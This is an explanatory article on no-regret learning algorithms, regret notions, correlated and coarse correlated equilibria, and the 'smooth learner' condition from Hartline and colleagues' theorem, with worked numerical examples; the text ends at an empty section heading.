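# Smooth learning algorithms and the limits on their convergence to equilibrium

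## What is no-regret learning, and which equilibria can it reach?

No-regret learning is a branch of game theory and computer science that studies rules for making repeated decisions. These rules choose actions, observe the payoffs, and in the long run do about as well as some simple benchmark that can be computed afterwards. Sellers and advertisers in online markets use learning algorithms to set prices and bids, so these rules often play against one another. An equilibrium is a state from which no player gains by departing alone. A proof of a few lines shows that play between no-regret rules settles into some kinds of equilibrium, but in general it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves a new obstacle to reaching equilibrium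 for "smooth learners", rules that move only gradually between two actions of nearly equal payoff.

### The repeated game

Two players, a learner and an opponent, play the same game for $T$ rounds. The number $T$ is the horizon. In round $t$ the learner chooses a probability distribution $p^t$ over its $n$ actions, and at the same moment the opponent chooses a distribution $q^t$ over its own. If $u(a,b)$ is the learner's payoff when it plays $a$ and the opponent plays $b$, then action $a$ is worth

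$$r^t_a = \sum_b q^t_b\, u(a,b)$$

to the learner in that round. After the round the learner sees the whole list $r^t_1, \dots, r^t_n$, including the payoffs of the actions it did not play. This is full feedback. Slivkins (2017), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of an investor who puts one dollar into one stock each morning and in the evening sees the prices of all the stocks.

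The learner needs no other information. Game theorists call its rule uncoupled because it does not use the opponent's payoff function.

A learner must randomise to guarantee no regret against every sequence of payoffs, including hostile ones. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short argument for this. Suppose a rule always puts its whole probability on one action. An adversary who knows the rule can assign a payoff of 0 to the action it is about to play and 1 to every other action, so the learner earns nothing. But the learner must have played some action in at most half of the rounds, and playing that action throughout would have earned at least half a point per round on average.

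### External and swap regret

It would be too much to ask a learner to match the best sequence of actions in hindsight. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, considers an adversary who tosses a coin each round to decide which of two actions pays 1 and which pays 0. The best sequence earns 1 every time, and no learner can expect more than one half. So the usual benchmark is weaker: the best single action, played in every round. External regret, which some authors call best-in-hindsight regret, is what that action would have earned per round, minus what the learner earned:

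$$\text{External regret} = \max_{a'} \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T r^t_{a'} \;-\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_a p^t_a\, r^t_a .$$

Swap regret has a more demanding benchmark. Take any rule $\sigma$ that assigns a replacement to each action (every 1 becomes a 3, say, every 2 stays a 2) and apply it to everything the learner did. Swap regret is the most that any such rule would have gained:

$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\sigma} \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_a p^t_a\, r^t_{\sigma(a)} \;-\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_a p^t_a\, r^t_a .$$

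The possible choices of $\sigma$ include those that replace every action with a single fixed action, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. They also include the one that changes nothing, so swap regret is never negative, although external regret can be.

Four rounds are enough to show how the two differ. The payoffs below change halfway through and come from a small table in Hartline and colleagues' proof. Learners A and B make the same choices until the last round.

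| Round | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Action 3 pays | A plays | B plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | −1 | 0 | 0 | earns 1 | earns 0 |

No fixed action earns more than 0 over the four rounds. Learner B also earns 0, so its external regret is 0. But B played action 3 in a round when action 2 had a payoff of 1. The rule "replace 3 with 2" would have raised B's total by 1, so B's swap regret is 1/4 per round.

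Learner A earned 1, more than any fixed action would have, so its external regret is −1/4. Its swap regret is 0 because replacing either action it played with another would not have earned more. In the three rounds when A played action 1, it earned 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, while action 2 would have earned −1 and action 3 would have earned 0. In round 4, A played the best action. A did better than every fixed action because it switched actions at about the time the payoffs changed.

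A learner has no external regret if its external regret per round goes to zero or stays below zero as the horizon grows. No swap regret is defined the same way. A learner with no swap regret also has no external regret, but the reverse isn't always true, and Learner B's record suggests why.

### Rules that achieve no regret

The standard example of a no-external-regret rule is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. It keeps a running total $U_a$ of what each action would have earned in all past rounds, and plays each action with probability proportional to an exponential of that total:

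$$p^t_a = \frac{(1+\eta)^{U_a/h}}{\sum_{a'} (1+\eta)^{U_{a'}/h}}, \qquad U_a = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} r^s_a .$$

Here payoffs lie between 0 and $h$. (If some are negative, adding a constant to all of them can make them nonnegative without changing the probabilities or the regret.) The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly past payoffs affect the probabilities. In the first round every total is zero, so the rule gives all actions equal probability. Suppose there are two actions, $h = 1$, and after three rounds one action has had a payoff of 1 each time and the other 0. With $\eta = 1$, the weights are 8 and 1, so the better action has probability 8/9. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights are 1.331 and 1, so its probability is only 0.57.

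Against any sequence of payoffs, as Hartline states the guarantee, the expected total payoff of multiplicative weights is at least $(1-\eta)$ times that of the best fixed action, less $(h/\eta)\ln n$. The best action cannot earn more than $hT$, so

$$\text{External regret} \;\le\; \eta h + \frac{h \ln n}{\eta T}.$$

With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.011 per round. Choosing a suitable $\eta$ for each horizon makes both terms go to zero as $T$ grows. The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, so even a very long list of actions adds little to it.

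Multiplicative weights has no such guarantee for swap regret. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) gives a general way to turn a learner with no external regret into one with no swap regret. It runs $n$ copies of the original learner, one for each action. In every round, copy $a$ proposes a distribution over all $n$ actions, and these proposals form the rows of a matrix $Q$. The combined rule then plays a distribution $p$ that satisfies $pQ = p$, which always exists because $Q$ is the transition matrix of a Markov chain. Because $pQ = p$, drawing an action from $p$ is equivalent to drawing a copy $a$ with probability $p_a$ and then drawing an action from that copy's proposal. Copy $a$ then receives the round's payoffs multiplied by $p_a$, so its regret counts only the share of play that fell on action $a$. If copy $a$ has no external regret on these scaled payoffs,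 then no single replacement for action $a$ would have gained much. Summing over the copies gives a swap regret of at most $n$ times the external regret of one copy.

### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

All three equilibrium concepts describe a joint distribution $\tau$ over pairs of actions $(a,b)$. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so $\tau(a,b)$ is the probability of $a$ times the probability of $b$. Neither player can raise their expected payoff by changing their own distribution while the other's stays fixed.

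A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair $(a,b)$ from $\tau$ and privately recommends $a$ to one player and $b$ to the other. Each player knows $\tau$ and their own recommendation, but not the other's. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if following the recommendation is always a best response for both. For the learner this means

$$\sum_b \tau(a,b)\,u(a,b) \;\ge\; \sum_b \tau(a,b)\,u(a',b) \quad\text{for every } a \text{ and every } a'.$$

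A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. The players must decide before they hear anything, and each has only the choice between committing to the recommendation and playing some fixed action regardless:

$$\sum_{a,b} \tau(a,b)\,u(a,b) \;\ge\; \sum_{a,b} \tau(a,b)\,u(a',b) \quad\text{for every } a'.$$

Summing the earlier condition over $a$ gives this one, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players randomise independently is a Nash equilibrium.

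Roughgarden illustrates correlated equilibrium with a traffic light. Two drivers reach a junction, and each can stop or go. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Go | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

The light picks (Stop, Go) or (Go, Stop) with equal probability. A driver who sees green knows the other has red and prefers to go, while a driver who sees red prefers to stop. This is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because two drivers who each independently went half the time would crash a quarter of the time. In the only Nash equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each goes with probability 1/6.

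Hartline distinguishes coarse correlated equilibria from correlated equilibria with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 to both players. The mediator recommends (scissors, paper) or (paper, scissors) with equal probability, so each player wins half the time and averages 0. Committing beforehand to rock would also average 0, and committing to paper or scissors would average far less because of the ties, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play paper knows that the other has been told to play scissors, and would do better by playing rock.

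### What the record of play converges to

The link between regret and equilibrium runs through the record of play, the joint distribution of both players' actions averaged over all rounds:

$$\tau_T(a,b) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T p^t_a\, q^t_b .$$

Substitute the definition of $r^t_a$ into the formula for external regret, and the sums over rounds collapse into sums over $\tau_T$:

$$\text{External regret} = \max_{a'} \sum_{a,b}\tau_T(a,b)\,u(a',b) \;-\; \sum_{a,b}\tau_T(a,b)\,u(a,b).$$

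When it is positive, this is exactly the amount by which the record misses the learner's condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. If both players have no external regret, the amount shrinks to nothing for each of them, and the record converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The same substitution in the formula for swap regret gives

$$\text{Swap regret} = \sum_a \max_{a'} \sum_b \tau_T(a,b)\,\bigl[u(a',b)-u(a,b)\bigr],$$

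which is the total amount by which the record misses the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. Two players with no swap regret therefore lead the record to the set of correlated equilibria. One can picture the mediator as someone who picks a past round at random and recommends what the players did in it. A rule for deviating from the mediator's advice is then the same object as a rule for rewriting one's own past play.

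Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000, showed that simple learning rules reach correlated equilibria in this way. According to Roughgarden, multiplicative weights brings the record within $\varepsilon$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $(\ln m)/\varepsilon^2$, where $m$ is the largest number of actions any player has. The rules of Foster and Vohra and of Hart and Mas-Colell, which reach the stricter correlated equilibria, have a weaker guarantee in his account, with a number of rounds that is polynomial rather than logarithmic in the number of actions.

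Neither guarantee gives a Nash equilibrium. The players randomise independently in each round, so the joint distribution in round $t$ is the product of $p^t$ and $q^t$, but an average of products is generally not a product. For example, suppose the two drivers have no traffic light and take turns, playing (Stop, Go) in odd rounds and (Go, Stop) in even ones. The average over rounds puts probability 1/2 on each of these pairs and 0 on a crash, as the traffic light does. The drivers' choices are correlated in this average because both vary with the round number.

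Taking turns satisfies any regret guarantee. Each driver earns 1/2 per round. Always stopping would earn 0 and always going would earn −2, so both have an external regret of −1/2, and no rule for replacing one action with another would have helped either of them. But the drivers' average behavior, taken separately, is not a Nash equilibrium. Each goes half the time, and if they did this independently, each would expect −1 per round and could do better by always stopping.

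The record can also converge when the last iterate, the strategies that the players use in the current round, does not. In Hartline's example, two players take turns best-responding to each other in the rock-paper-scissors game with punished ties. Starting from (rock, scissors), play cycles forever through all six pairs of moves that don't tie. The record converges to the even mix of these pairs, a correlated equilibrium in which each player has an expected payoff of 0, but the strategies never converge. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly and independently, and each has an expected payoff of −2.

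None of this shows that no-regret learners always stay away from Nash equilibria. The guarantee merely permits them to, and what a particular learner does depends on more than its regret. (That Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general is a separate obstacle.)

### The exception of zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, no external regret does lead to a Nash equilibrium, provided one looks at the players' separate averages. Write $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for the learner's and the opponent's distributions averaged over time, $v$ for the learner's average payoff per round, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for their external regrets. The opponent's average payoff is then $-v$. The two definitions of regret give

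$$\max_{a} u(a,\bar q) = v + R_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v = \min_{b} u(\bar p, b) + R_2 .$$

The minimum over $b$ is at most $u(\bar p,\bar q)$, the learner's payoff if both play their averages. So $v \le u(\bar p,\bar q) + R_2$, and substituting this into the equation on the left shows that no action earns the learner more than $u(\bar p,\bar q) + R_1 + R_2$ against $\bar q$. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the opponent can also gain at most $R_1 + R_2$ by deviating. The pair $(\bar p,\bar q)$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium up to an error of $R_1 + R_2$, which is how Slivkins states the result. The error vanishes when both players have no external regret.

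Hartline writes that the three equilibrium concepts coincide in two-player zero-sum games, which is true of the payoffs and of each player's average strategy, but the joint distribution can still be correlated. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie gives both players 0, an even mix of the three ties is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players are not choosing independently, since their moves always match, but each player's average strategy is still the even mix played in the Nash equilibrium.

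The proof depends on $v$ appearing in both equations. The learner's regret bounds $v$ from below, and the opponent's regret bounds it from above, because in a zero-sum game the opponent's payoff is $-v$. In other games the opponent's regret does not limit what the learner earns. The two drivers who take turns each earn 1/2, but they would each earn −1 if they played their average strategies independently.

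## What does it mean to respond smoothly to a small payoff gap?

A regret guarantee limits what a learner loses over a whole run of play but doesn't determine how fast it reacts when one action turns out slightly better than another, so two rules with similar guarantees can react at very different speeds. Hartline and colleagues' theorem concerns learners that react slowly when the difference is tiny. They define this class through a test with only two actions, and the smooth learner faces exactly that situation in the theorem's games.

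### The two-action test

One action has payoff 0 in every round and the other has payoff $\varepsilon > 0$, regardless of what the learner does. The payoff gap is $\varepsilon$. With full feedback, the learner can tell after one round which action had the higher payoff. We write $w_t$ for the probability that the learner plays the worse action in round $t$.

The learner is smooth if, for every horizon $T$, there is a payoff gap $\varepsilon(T)$ at which $w_t$ meets two conditions. It must fall or stay level over time, except in a vanishing share of rounds: after deleting at most $h(T)\cdot T$ of the $T$ rounds, where $h(T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, the remaining probabilities never rise. The learner must also play the worse action noticeably more often in the first half of the run than in the second:

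$$\sum_{t\,\le\, T/2} w_t \;\ge\; cT + \sum_{t\,>\,T/2} w_t$$

for all large $T$, with a constant $c > 0$ that does not depend on $T$. The two half-sums are the expected numbers of rounds in which the learner plays the worse action in each half of the run. Each half has $T/2$ rounds, so the average probability of the worse action must drop by at least $2c$ from one half to the next.

To pass, a learner must keep playing the worse action for a good part of the run and then play it substantially less. A learner that abandons the worse action at once fails because both half-sums are small, and one that never abandons it fails because they are equal.

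A learner that happened to start with almost no probability on the worse action could not pass either. Before the first round, the learner has no information that separates the two actions, and it plays at least one of them with probability 1/2 or more. Hartline and colleagues therefore deal with this problem by giving that action the payoff of 0.

### Why the gap depends on the horizon

No fixed gap will do for a learner with no regret. The better action earns $\varepsilon$ per round and the learner earns $(1-w_t)\,\varepsilon$, so in this test

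$$\text{External regret} = \varepsilon \cdot \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T w_t .$$

If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed while the regret goes to zero, the average of $w_t$ must also go to zero, and the difference between the half-sums becomes a vanishing share of $T$. So the gap has to shrink as the horizon grows. But if it shrinks too fast, the learner can't respond to it within $T$ rounds.

Multiplicative weights shows both failures. The worse action's total stays at 0 and the better action's total grows by $\varepsilon$ each round, so with payoffs between 0 and 1 the rule gives

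$$w_t = \frac{1}{1+(1+\eta)^{\varepsilon (t-1)}} .$$

The table below uses a horizon of 10,000 rounds and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Payoff gap $\varepsilon$ | $w_t$ at the start | $w_t$ halfway | $w_t$ at the end | First half-sum | Second half-sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.495 | 2,494 | 2,481 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1,902 | 937 | 965 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 140 | almost 0 | 140 |

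With a gap of 0.5, $w_t$ falls below 0.1 after about 440 rounds and below 0.01 after about 920. With a gap of 0.02, the shift is still under way when the run ends. With a gap of 0.0002, the better action is only 2 points ahead after 10,000 rounds, and the learner barely moves.

The definition concerns how differences like the 12 and 140 above grow with the horizon $T$. If the learning rate is $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.01 at this horizon, and the gap is fixed at 0.5, the learner plays the worse action about $1.4\sqrt T$ times. With a gap of $2/T$, the half-sums differ by about $\sqrt T/8$. As a share of $T$, both quantities shrink to zero as $T$ grows. With a gap of $2/\sqrt T$, the difference stays close to a tenth of $T$ at every horizon.

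The gap does not need to be chosen precisely. When $\eta$ is small, the path of multiplicative weights depends almost entirely on the product $\eta\varepsilon T$, and any product between 1 and 10 leaves a difference of more than 5% of $T$. In the example, this range includes every gap from 0.01 to 0.1. The largest difference that multiplicative weights can produce from an even start is about 11.5% of $T$, which occurs when the product is about 3.6.

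### Three standard rules that pass

Hartline and colleagues prove that three common rules are smooth. For multiplicative weights, they assume that $\eta$ goes to zero and $\eta T$ goes to infinity as the horizon grows, which are also the conditions under which its regret bound vanishes. They set $\varepsilon = 2/(\eta T)$. Since $(1+\eta)^{1/\eta}$ approaches $e$ for small $\eta$, the formula for $w_t$ becomes

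$$w_t \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{2t/T}},$$

which falls throughout. Replacing the sums by integrals gives half-sums of

$$\frac T2\left(1-\ln\frac{1+e}{2}\right) \approx 0.190\,T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac T2\left(1-\ln\frac{1+e^2}{1+e}\right) \approx 0.093\,T .$$

The gap of 0.02 in the table is this choice for $\eta = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$.

Follow-the-perturbed-leader gets its randomness in a different way. In each round it adds a fresh random bonus to every action's past total and plays the action with the highest result. It draws the bonuses independently from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\eta$. In the test, the worse action is $\varepsilon(t-1)$ points behind in round $t$, so the learner plays it only if its bonus exceeds the other action's bonus by at least that much. The difference between two such bonuses has a two-sided exponential distribution, which gives

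$$w_t = \tfrac12\, e^{-\eta\varepsilon(t-1)} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/(\eta T)$, this probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.18 over the run. The half-sums are about $0.197\,T$ and $0.119\,T$.

Projected gradient ascent keeps no running totals. It adds the latest payoffs, multiplied by a step size $\eta_t$, directly to its current probabilities, and then moves to the nearest point that is a probability distribution. In the test, $(w_t,\, 1-w_t)$ first becomes $(w_t,\, 1-w_t+\eta_t\varepsilon)$. The two numbers now sum to $1+\eta_t\varepsilon$, and the projection subtracts half of the excess from each, stopping at zero:

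$$w_{t+1} = \max\left\{\, w_t - \frac{\varepsilon\,\eta_t}{2},\; 0 \right\} .$$

The proof takes step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ and sets the gap to $\varepsilon = w_1/(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_{T/2})$, so that $w_t$ falls to half its initial value by the middle of the run. It then pairs each round $t$ in the first half with round $t+T/2$ in the second. The step sizes shrink slowly enough that $w_t$ falls by at least a constant amount between the two rounds of any pair. Summed over the $T/2$ pairs, this makes the total of $w_t$ over the first half exceed the total over the second by at least a constant times $T$. If the step sizes are exactly $1/\sqrt t$ and $w_1 = 1/2$, the probability $w_t$ falls to 0.25 halfway and about 0.15 at the end, and the two totals are about $0.167\,T$ and $0.098\,T$.

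The right gap depends on the learner as well as the horizon. For gradient ascent with these step sizes and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a gap of about 0.0036. At a gap of 0.02, which suits multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.01$, gradient ascent would stop playing the worse action after about 660 rounds.

### The no-swap-regret versions

All three rules have no external regret, and Blum and Mansour's method turns each into a rule with no swap regret. Hartline and colleagues show that the resulting rules are also smooth. Their theorem covers a smooth learner playing an opponent with no swap regret, so this result extends the theorem to games in which both players have no swap regret.

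With two actions, the method runs two copies of the original rule. Let $x_t$ be the probability with which the copy responsible for the worse action recommends that action, and let $y_t$ be the same probability for the copy responsible for the better action. The combined rule must satisfy $w_t = w_t x_t + (1-w_t)\,y_t$, and therefore

$$w_t = \frac{y_t}{1-x_t+y_t} .$$

One copy receives the round's payoffs multiplied by $w_t$, and the other receives them multiplied by $1-w_t$. Scaling changes the size of the gap but not its direction, so both copies' payoffs favor the better action in every round. Neither $x_t$ nor $y_t$ ever rises. Since $w_t$ is increasing in both, it never rises either.

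If both copies start at 1/2, then $w_t$ stays at or below 1/2, so the copy responsible for the better action receives a gap between $\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon$ in every round. This is close to the original test, and because the copy responds gradually, the combined rule does too. If $y_t$ falls by $\delta$ between a round and its partner half a run later, then $w_t$ falls by at least $2\delta/9$.

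The constants in this proof are small, with $\delta$ about 0.014 for multiplicative weights. The actual movement is much larger. With $\varepsilon = 2/(\eta T)$, the combined rule's $w_t$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.37 halfway and 0.25 at the end. Its half-sums are about $0.219\,T$ and $0.155\,T$, so it moves more slowly than ordinary multiplicative weights but clearly passes the test.

### Smooth and mean-based learners

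In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a seller who offers an item in each of $T$ rounds to a buyer whose bids come from a learning algorithm. They call a learner $\gamma$-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's total past payoff is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's. A learner is mean-based if this holds for some $\gamma$ that goes to zero as $T$ grows. They showed that a seller can collect almost the item's full value from a mean-based buyer by giving the item away at first and charging high prices later, because the early rewards keep the buyer bidding high.

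Durmann and Kleber (2026) point out in *Mean-based algorithms* that $\gamma$ is both the threshold at which an action counts as bad and the cap on how often the learner may play a bad action. They also note that a regret guarantee describes past performance, while the mean-based property limits what the learner will do in the next round. The property is easy to achieve under full feedback because the learner knows every action's total payoff exactly. They prove that $\gamma$ cannot shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt t$ if the learner observes only the payoff of the action it played and does not know the horizon.

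Multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are both mean-based and smooth. For multiplicative weights, both properties follow from the same formula. An action $D$ points behind has probability at most about $e^{-\eta D}$, so the learner shifts to the leading action when the lead is around $1/\eta$. The mean-based property concerns leads much larger than $1/\eta$, where the trailing action's probability is tiny. The smoothness test sets the gap so that the lead reaches only $2/\eta$ in the last round.

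These ranges are far apart in the earlier example. To prove that multiplicative weights is mean-based, Braverman and colleagues use $\gamma = 2\ln(\eta T)/(\eta T)$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this is about 0.092, so the threshold is a lead of 921 points. At a gap of 0.02, the better action is only 200 points ahead when the run ends, so the mean-based property with this $\gamma$ never restricts $w_t$. At a gap of 0.5, the lead passes 921 after about 1,840 rounds. From then on, $w_t$ may not exceed 0.092, but it is already about 0.0001.

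Neither property implies the other. Follow-the-leader always plays the action with the highest average payoff so far, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, note that it is mean-based even with $\gamma = 0$. In the two-action test it plays the worse action in the first round at most, however small the gap, so it is not smooth. (Since it does not randomise, it has no regret guarantee against hostile payoffs either.)

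Projected gradient ascent is smooth but not mean-based. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) proves the second point using a long run of payoffs followed by a short reversal. Suppose action A has payoff 1 and action B has payoff 0 for 10,000 rounds, and then the payoffs switch. With step sizes of $1/\sqrt t$, gradient ascent reduces B's probability to zero well before the switch. Afterward, that probability rises by about 0.005 per round, so after about 200 rounds the learner plays B every time. Action B is still about 9,800 points behind in total payoff, so a mean-based learner would almost never play it. Multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.01$ would give it a probability of less than $10^{-40}$.

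The projection causes this. Once B's probability reaches zero, further bad payoffs cannot lower it, and the learner keeps no record of how far behind B has fallen. A short run of good payoffs is then enough to bring B back. Under multiplicative weights, B would first have to make up almost the whole deficit.

This difference affects whether a seller can manipulate a learner. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) also observe that gradient ascent is not mean-based, and show that a seller cannot manipulate bidders who use it in repeated first-price auctions. The theorem of Hartline and colleagues covers gradient ascent, which is among the most widely used optimisation methods, while a result limited to mean-based learners would not.

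Even a small change to multiplicative weights can produce a rule that is smooth but not mean-based. Deng and colleagues describe a version that multiplies each round's payoff by that round's learning rate, which falls over time. Payoffs from early rounds then permanently count for more than later ones, so the rule is not mean-based. It still passes the smoothness test. With rates of $1/\sqrt t$ and a gap of $1/\sqrt T$, its $w_t$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.12 over the run.

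### What the definition excludes

The definition rules out any learner that jumps to the better action almost immediately, however small the gap. Follow-the-leader is the simplest example. The definition also rules out scale-invariant no-regret learners. Their probabilities do not change when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, so shrinking the gap does not slow them down. Hartline and colleagues also exclude guess-and-verify rules, which try out strategies and can replace them abruptly.

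The formal definition is somewhat wider than its name suggests, because it does not limit the size of a single change. Durmann and Kleber propose a rule that classes an action as bad when its average payoff trails another's by more than a threshold that falls over time. It divides its play evenly among the actions that are not bad and rarely plays the others. In the two-action test with full feedback, it plays both actions equally until the threshold drops below $\varepsilon$, then abandons the worse one in a single step. For any horizon, one can choose the gap so that this step comes at the halfway point. The half-sums are then about $T/4$ and nearly zero, a larger difference than multiplicative weights can produce, even though the rule makes only one real change, and makes it abruptly. The definition requires that a small enough gap can delay the learner's response until well into the run.

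A smooth learner also need not have low regret. Multiplicative weights with a learning rate fixed at 1 passes the test with a gap of $2/T$, and its $w_t$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but its regret bound does not go to zero as the horizon grows. The test does not specify how a smooth learner behaves when the gap is large, when payoffs change over time or when it has more than two actions.

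## Why do learners with regret guarantees move gradually, and must they?

In the two-action test, a learner that dropped the worse action in round 2 would lose almost nothing. Multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and gradient ascent all take much longer to move away from it. Their regret guarantees have to hold for every sequence of payoffs, and on some sequences, responding quickly when one action has a small lead leads to high regret.

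### The cost of switching at once

Follow-the-leader puts all its probability on the action with the best total so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a short example in which this performs very badly. The example uses losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. One action's losses are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

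After round 1 the second action leads by half a point, so follow-the-leader plays it in round 2 and loses 1. The first action then leads by half a point, so the learner plays it in round 3 and loses 1 again. From round 2 onwards the learner loses 1 in every round, while each action loses 1 only in every other round. Over $T$ rounds the learner loses about $T$ and either fixed action loses about $T/2$, so the total regret (regret per round multiplied by $T$) is about $T/2$.

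Hartline notes that follow-the-leader is optimal when each round's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. De Rooij and colleagues prove that its total regret is at most the number of times the leader changes. If the draws are independent and one action is better on average, the leader changes only finitely many times. Follow-the-leader fails when the payoffs keep reversing a narrow lead.

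Hedge limits the damage by responding only weakly to such a lead. In the example the lead is always half a point, so Hedge with learning rate $\eta$ plays the leading action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta/2})$. When the leader loses 1, Hedge loses an amount equal to this probability, which exceeds 1/2 by about $\eta/8$ when $\eta$ is small. Over 1,000 rounds, the total regret is about 122 with $\eta = 1$, about 9 with $\eta = 0.0745$ and about 1 with $\eta = 0.01$. Follow-the-leader, the limit of Hedge as $\eta$ goes to infinity, has regret of about 500.

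### How to set the learning rate

A very small learning rate is expensive too, because the learner then takes a long time to find an action that really is better. For losses between 0 and 1 and $K$ actions, the standard bound on Hedge contains both costs:

$$\text{Total regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

(This version of Hedge uses the weight $e^{-\eta L}$ for an action with total loss $L$. For small $\eta$ it is nearly the same as the earlier formula with powers of $1+\eta$, and the constants here are better.)

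Hartline suggests comparing Hedge on an alternating sequence and on a constant one. With two actions, this comparison accounts for both terms. The alternating losses above produce a regret of about $\eta T/8$. If one action has payoff 1 and the other has payoff 0 in every round, Hedge plays the worse action with probability $1/(1+e^{\eta(t-1)})$. Over a long run, these probabilities add up to a regret of about $(\ln 2)/\eta$. The worst-case regret therefore lies between the larger of the two terms and their sum, so no sharper analysis could remove either term.

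The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \text{Total regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}} .$$

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is 0.0235 and the regret bound is 59. The last column of the table shows how long Hedge takes to reduce the worse action's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 when the payoff gap is 0.01.

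| Learning rate $\eta$ | $(\ln 2)/\eta$ | $\eta T/8$ | Bound on total regret | Rounds to reach 0.1 at a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1,250 | 1,251 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 125 | 132 | 2,200 |
| 0.0235 | 29 | 29 | 59 | 9,300 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1 | 694 | 220,000 |

With the best rate, the shift takes almost the whole run. This holds at every horizon $T$ if the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, as the best rate does.

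This slowness adds little regret. A learner that ignored a gap of 0.01 and split its play evenly for all 10,000 rounds would lose 50 points, which is within the bound of 59. Ignoring a gap of $1/\sqrt T$ adds about $\sqrt T$ to the total regret, and every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least that order. With a larger gap of 0.5, an even split would lose 2,500 points, but Hedge with the best rate lowers the worse action's probability to 0.1 within about 190 rounds.

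### Telling a small gap from noise

The payoffs in the two-action test are exact, but a learner usually can't rely on that. Suppose the worse action always yields 0, while the better one yields 1 with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and −1 otherwise. Each payoff from the better action has mean $\varepsilon$ and standard deviation about 1, so its total after $n$ rounds has mean $n\varepsilon$ and standard deviation about $\sqrt n$. The average lead exceeds the noise only once $n$ is larger than about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

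With a gap of 0.01, the better action leads by 10 points on average after 1,000 rounds, but the standard deviation of the lead is 32 points, so the better action is behind more than a third of the time. After 10,000 rounds, the average lead and its standard deviation are both 100 points, and the better action is still behind about one time in six.

No statistical test can do much better than this. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, adds up over independent rounds. Between a payoff of ±1 with average $\varepsilon$ and one with average 0, it is at most $2\varepsilon^2$ per round, or $2n\varepsilon^2$ over $n$ rounds. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between the two cases by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. A test that is right 99% of the time in both cases must give a positive result with probability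 at least 0.99 when the average is $\varepsilon$ and at most 0.01 when it is 0. These probabilities differ by at least 0.98, so $n$ must be at least $0.96/\varepsilon^2$, which is 9,600 rounds for a gap of 0.01.

A learner with 10,000 rounds therefore has just enough data to detect a gap of 0.01, and if it dropped an action much earlier, it would often drop the better one. Hartline and colleagues appeal to similar caution to motivate their definition, writing that algorithms with statistical guarantees generally adjust gradually because accumulated payoff differences or small gradients drive their updates.

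### A no-regret learner that reacts at once

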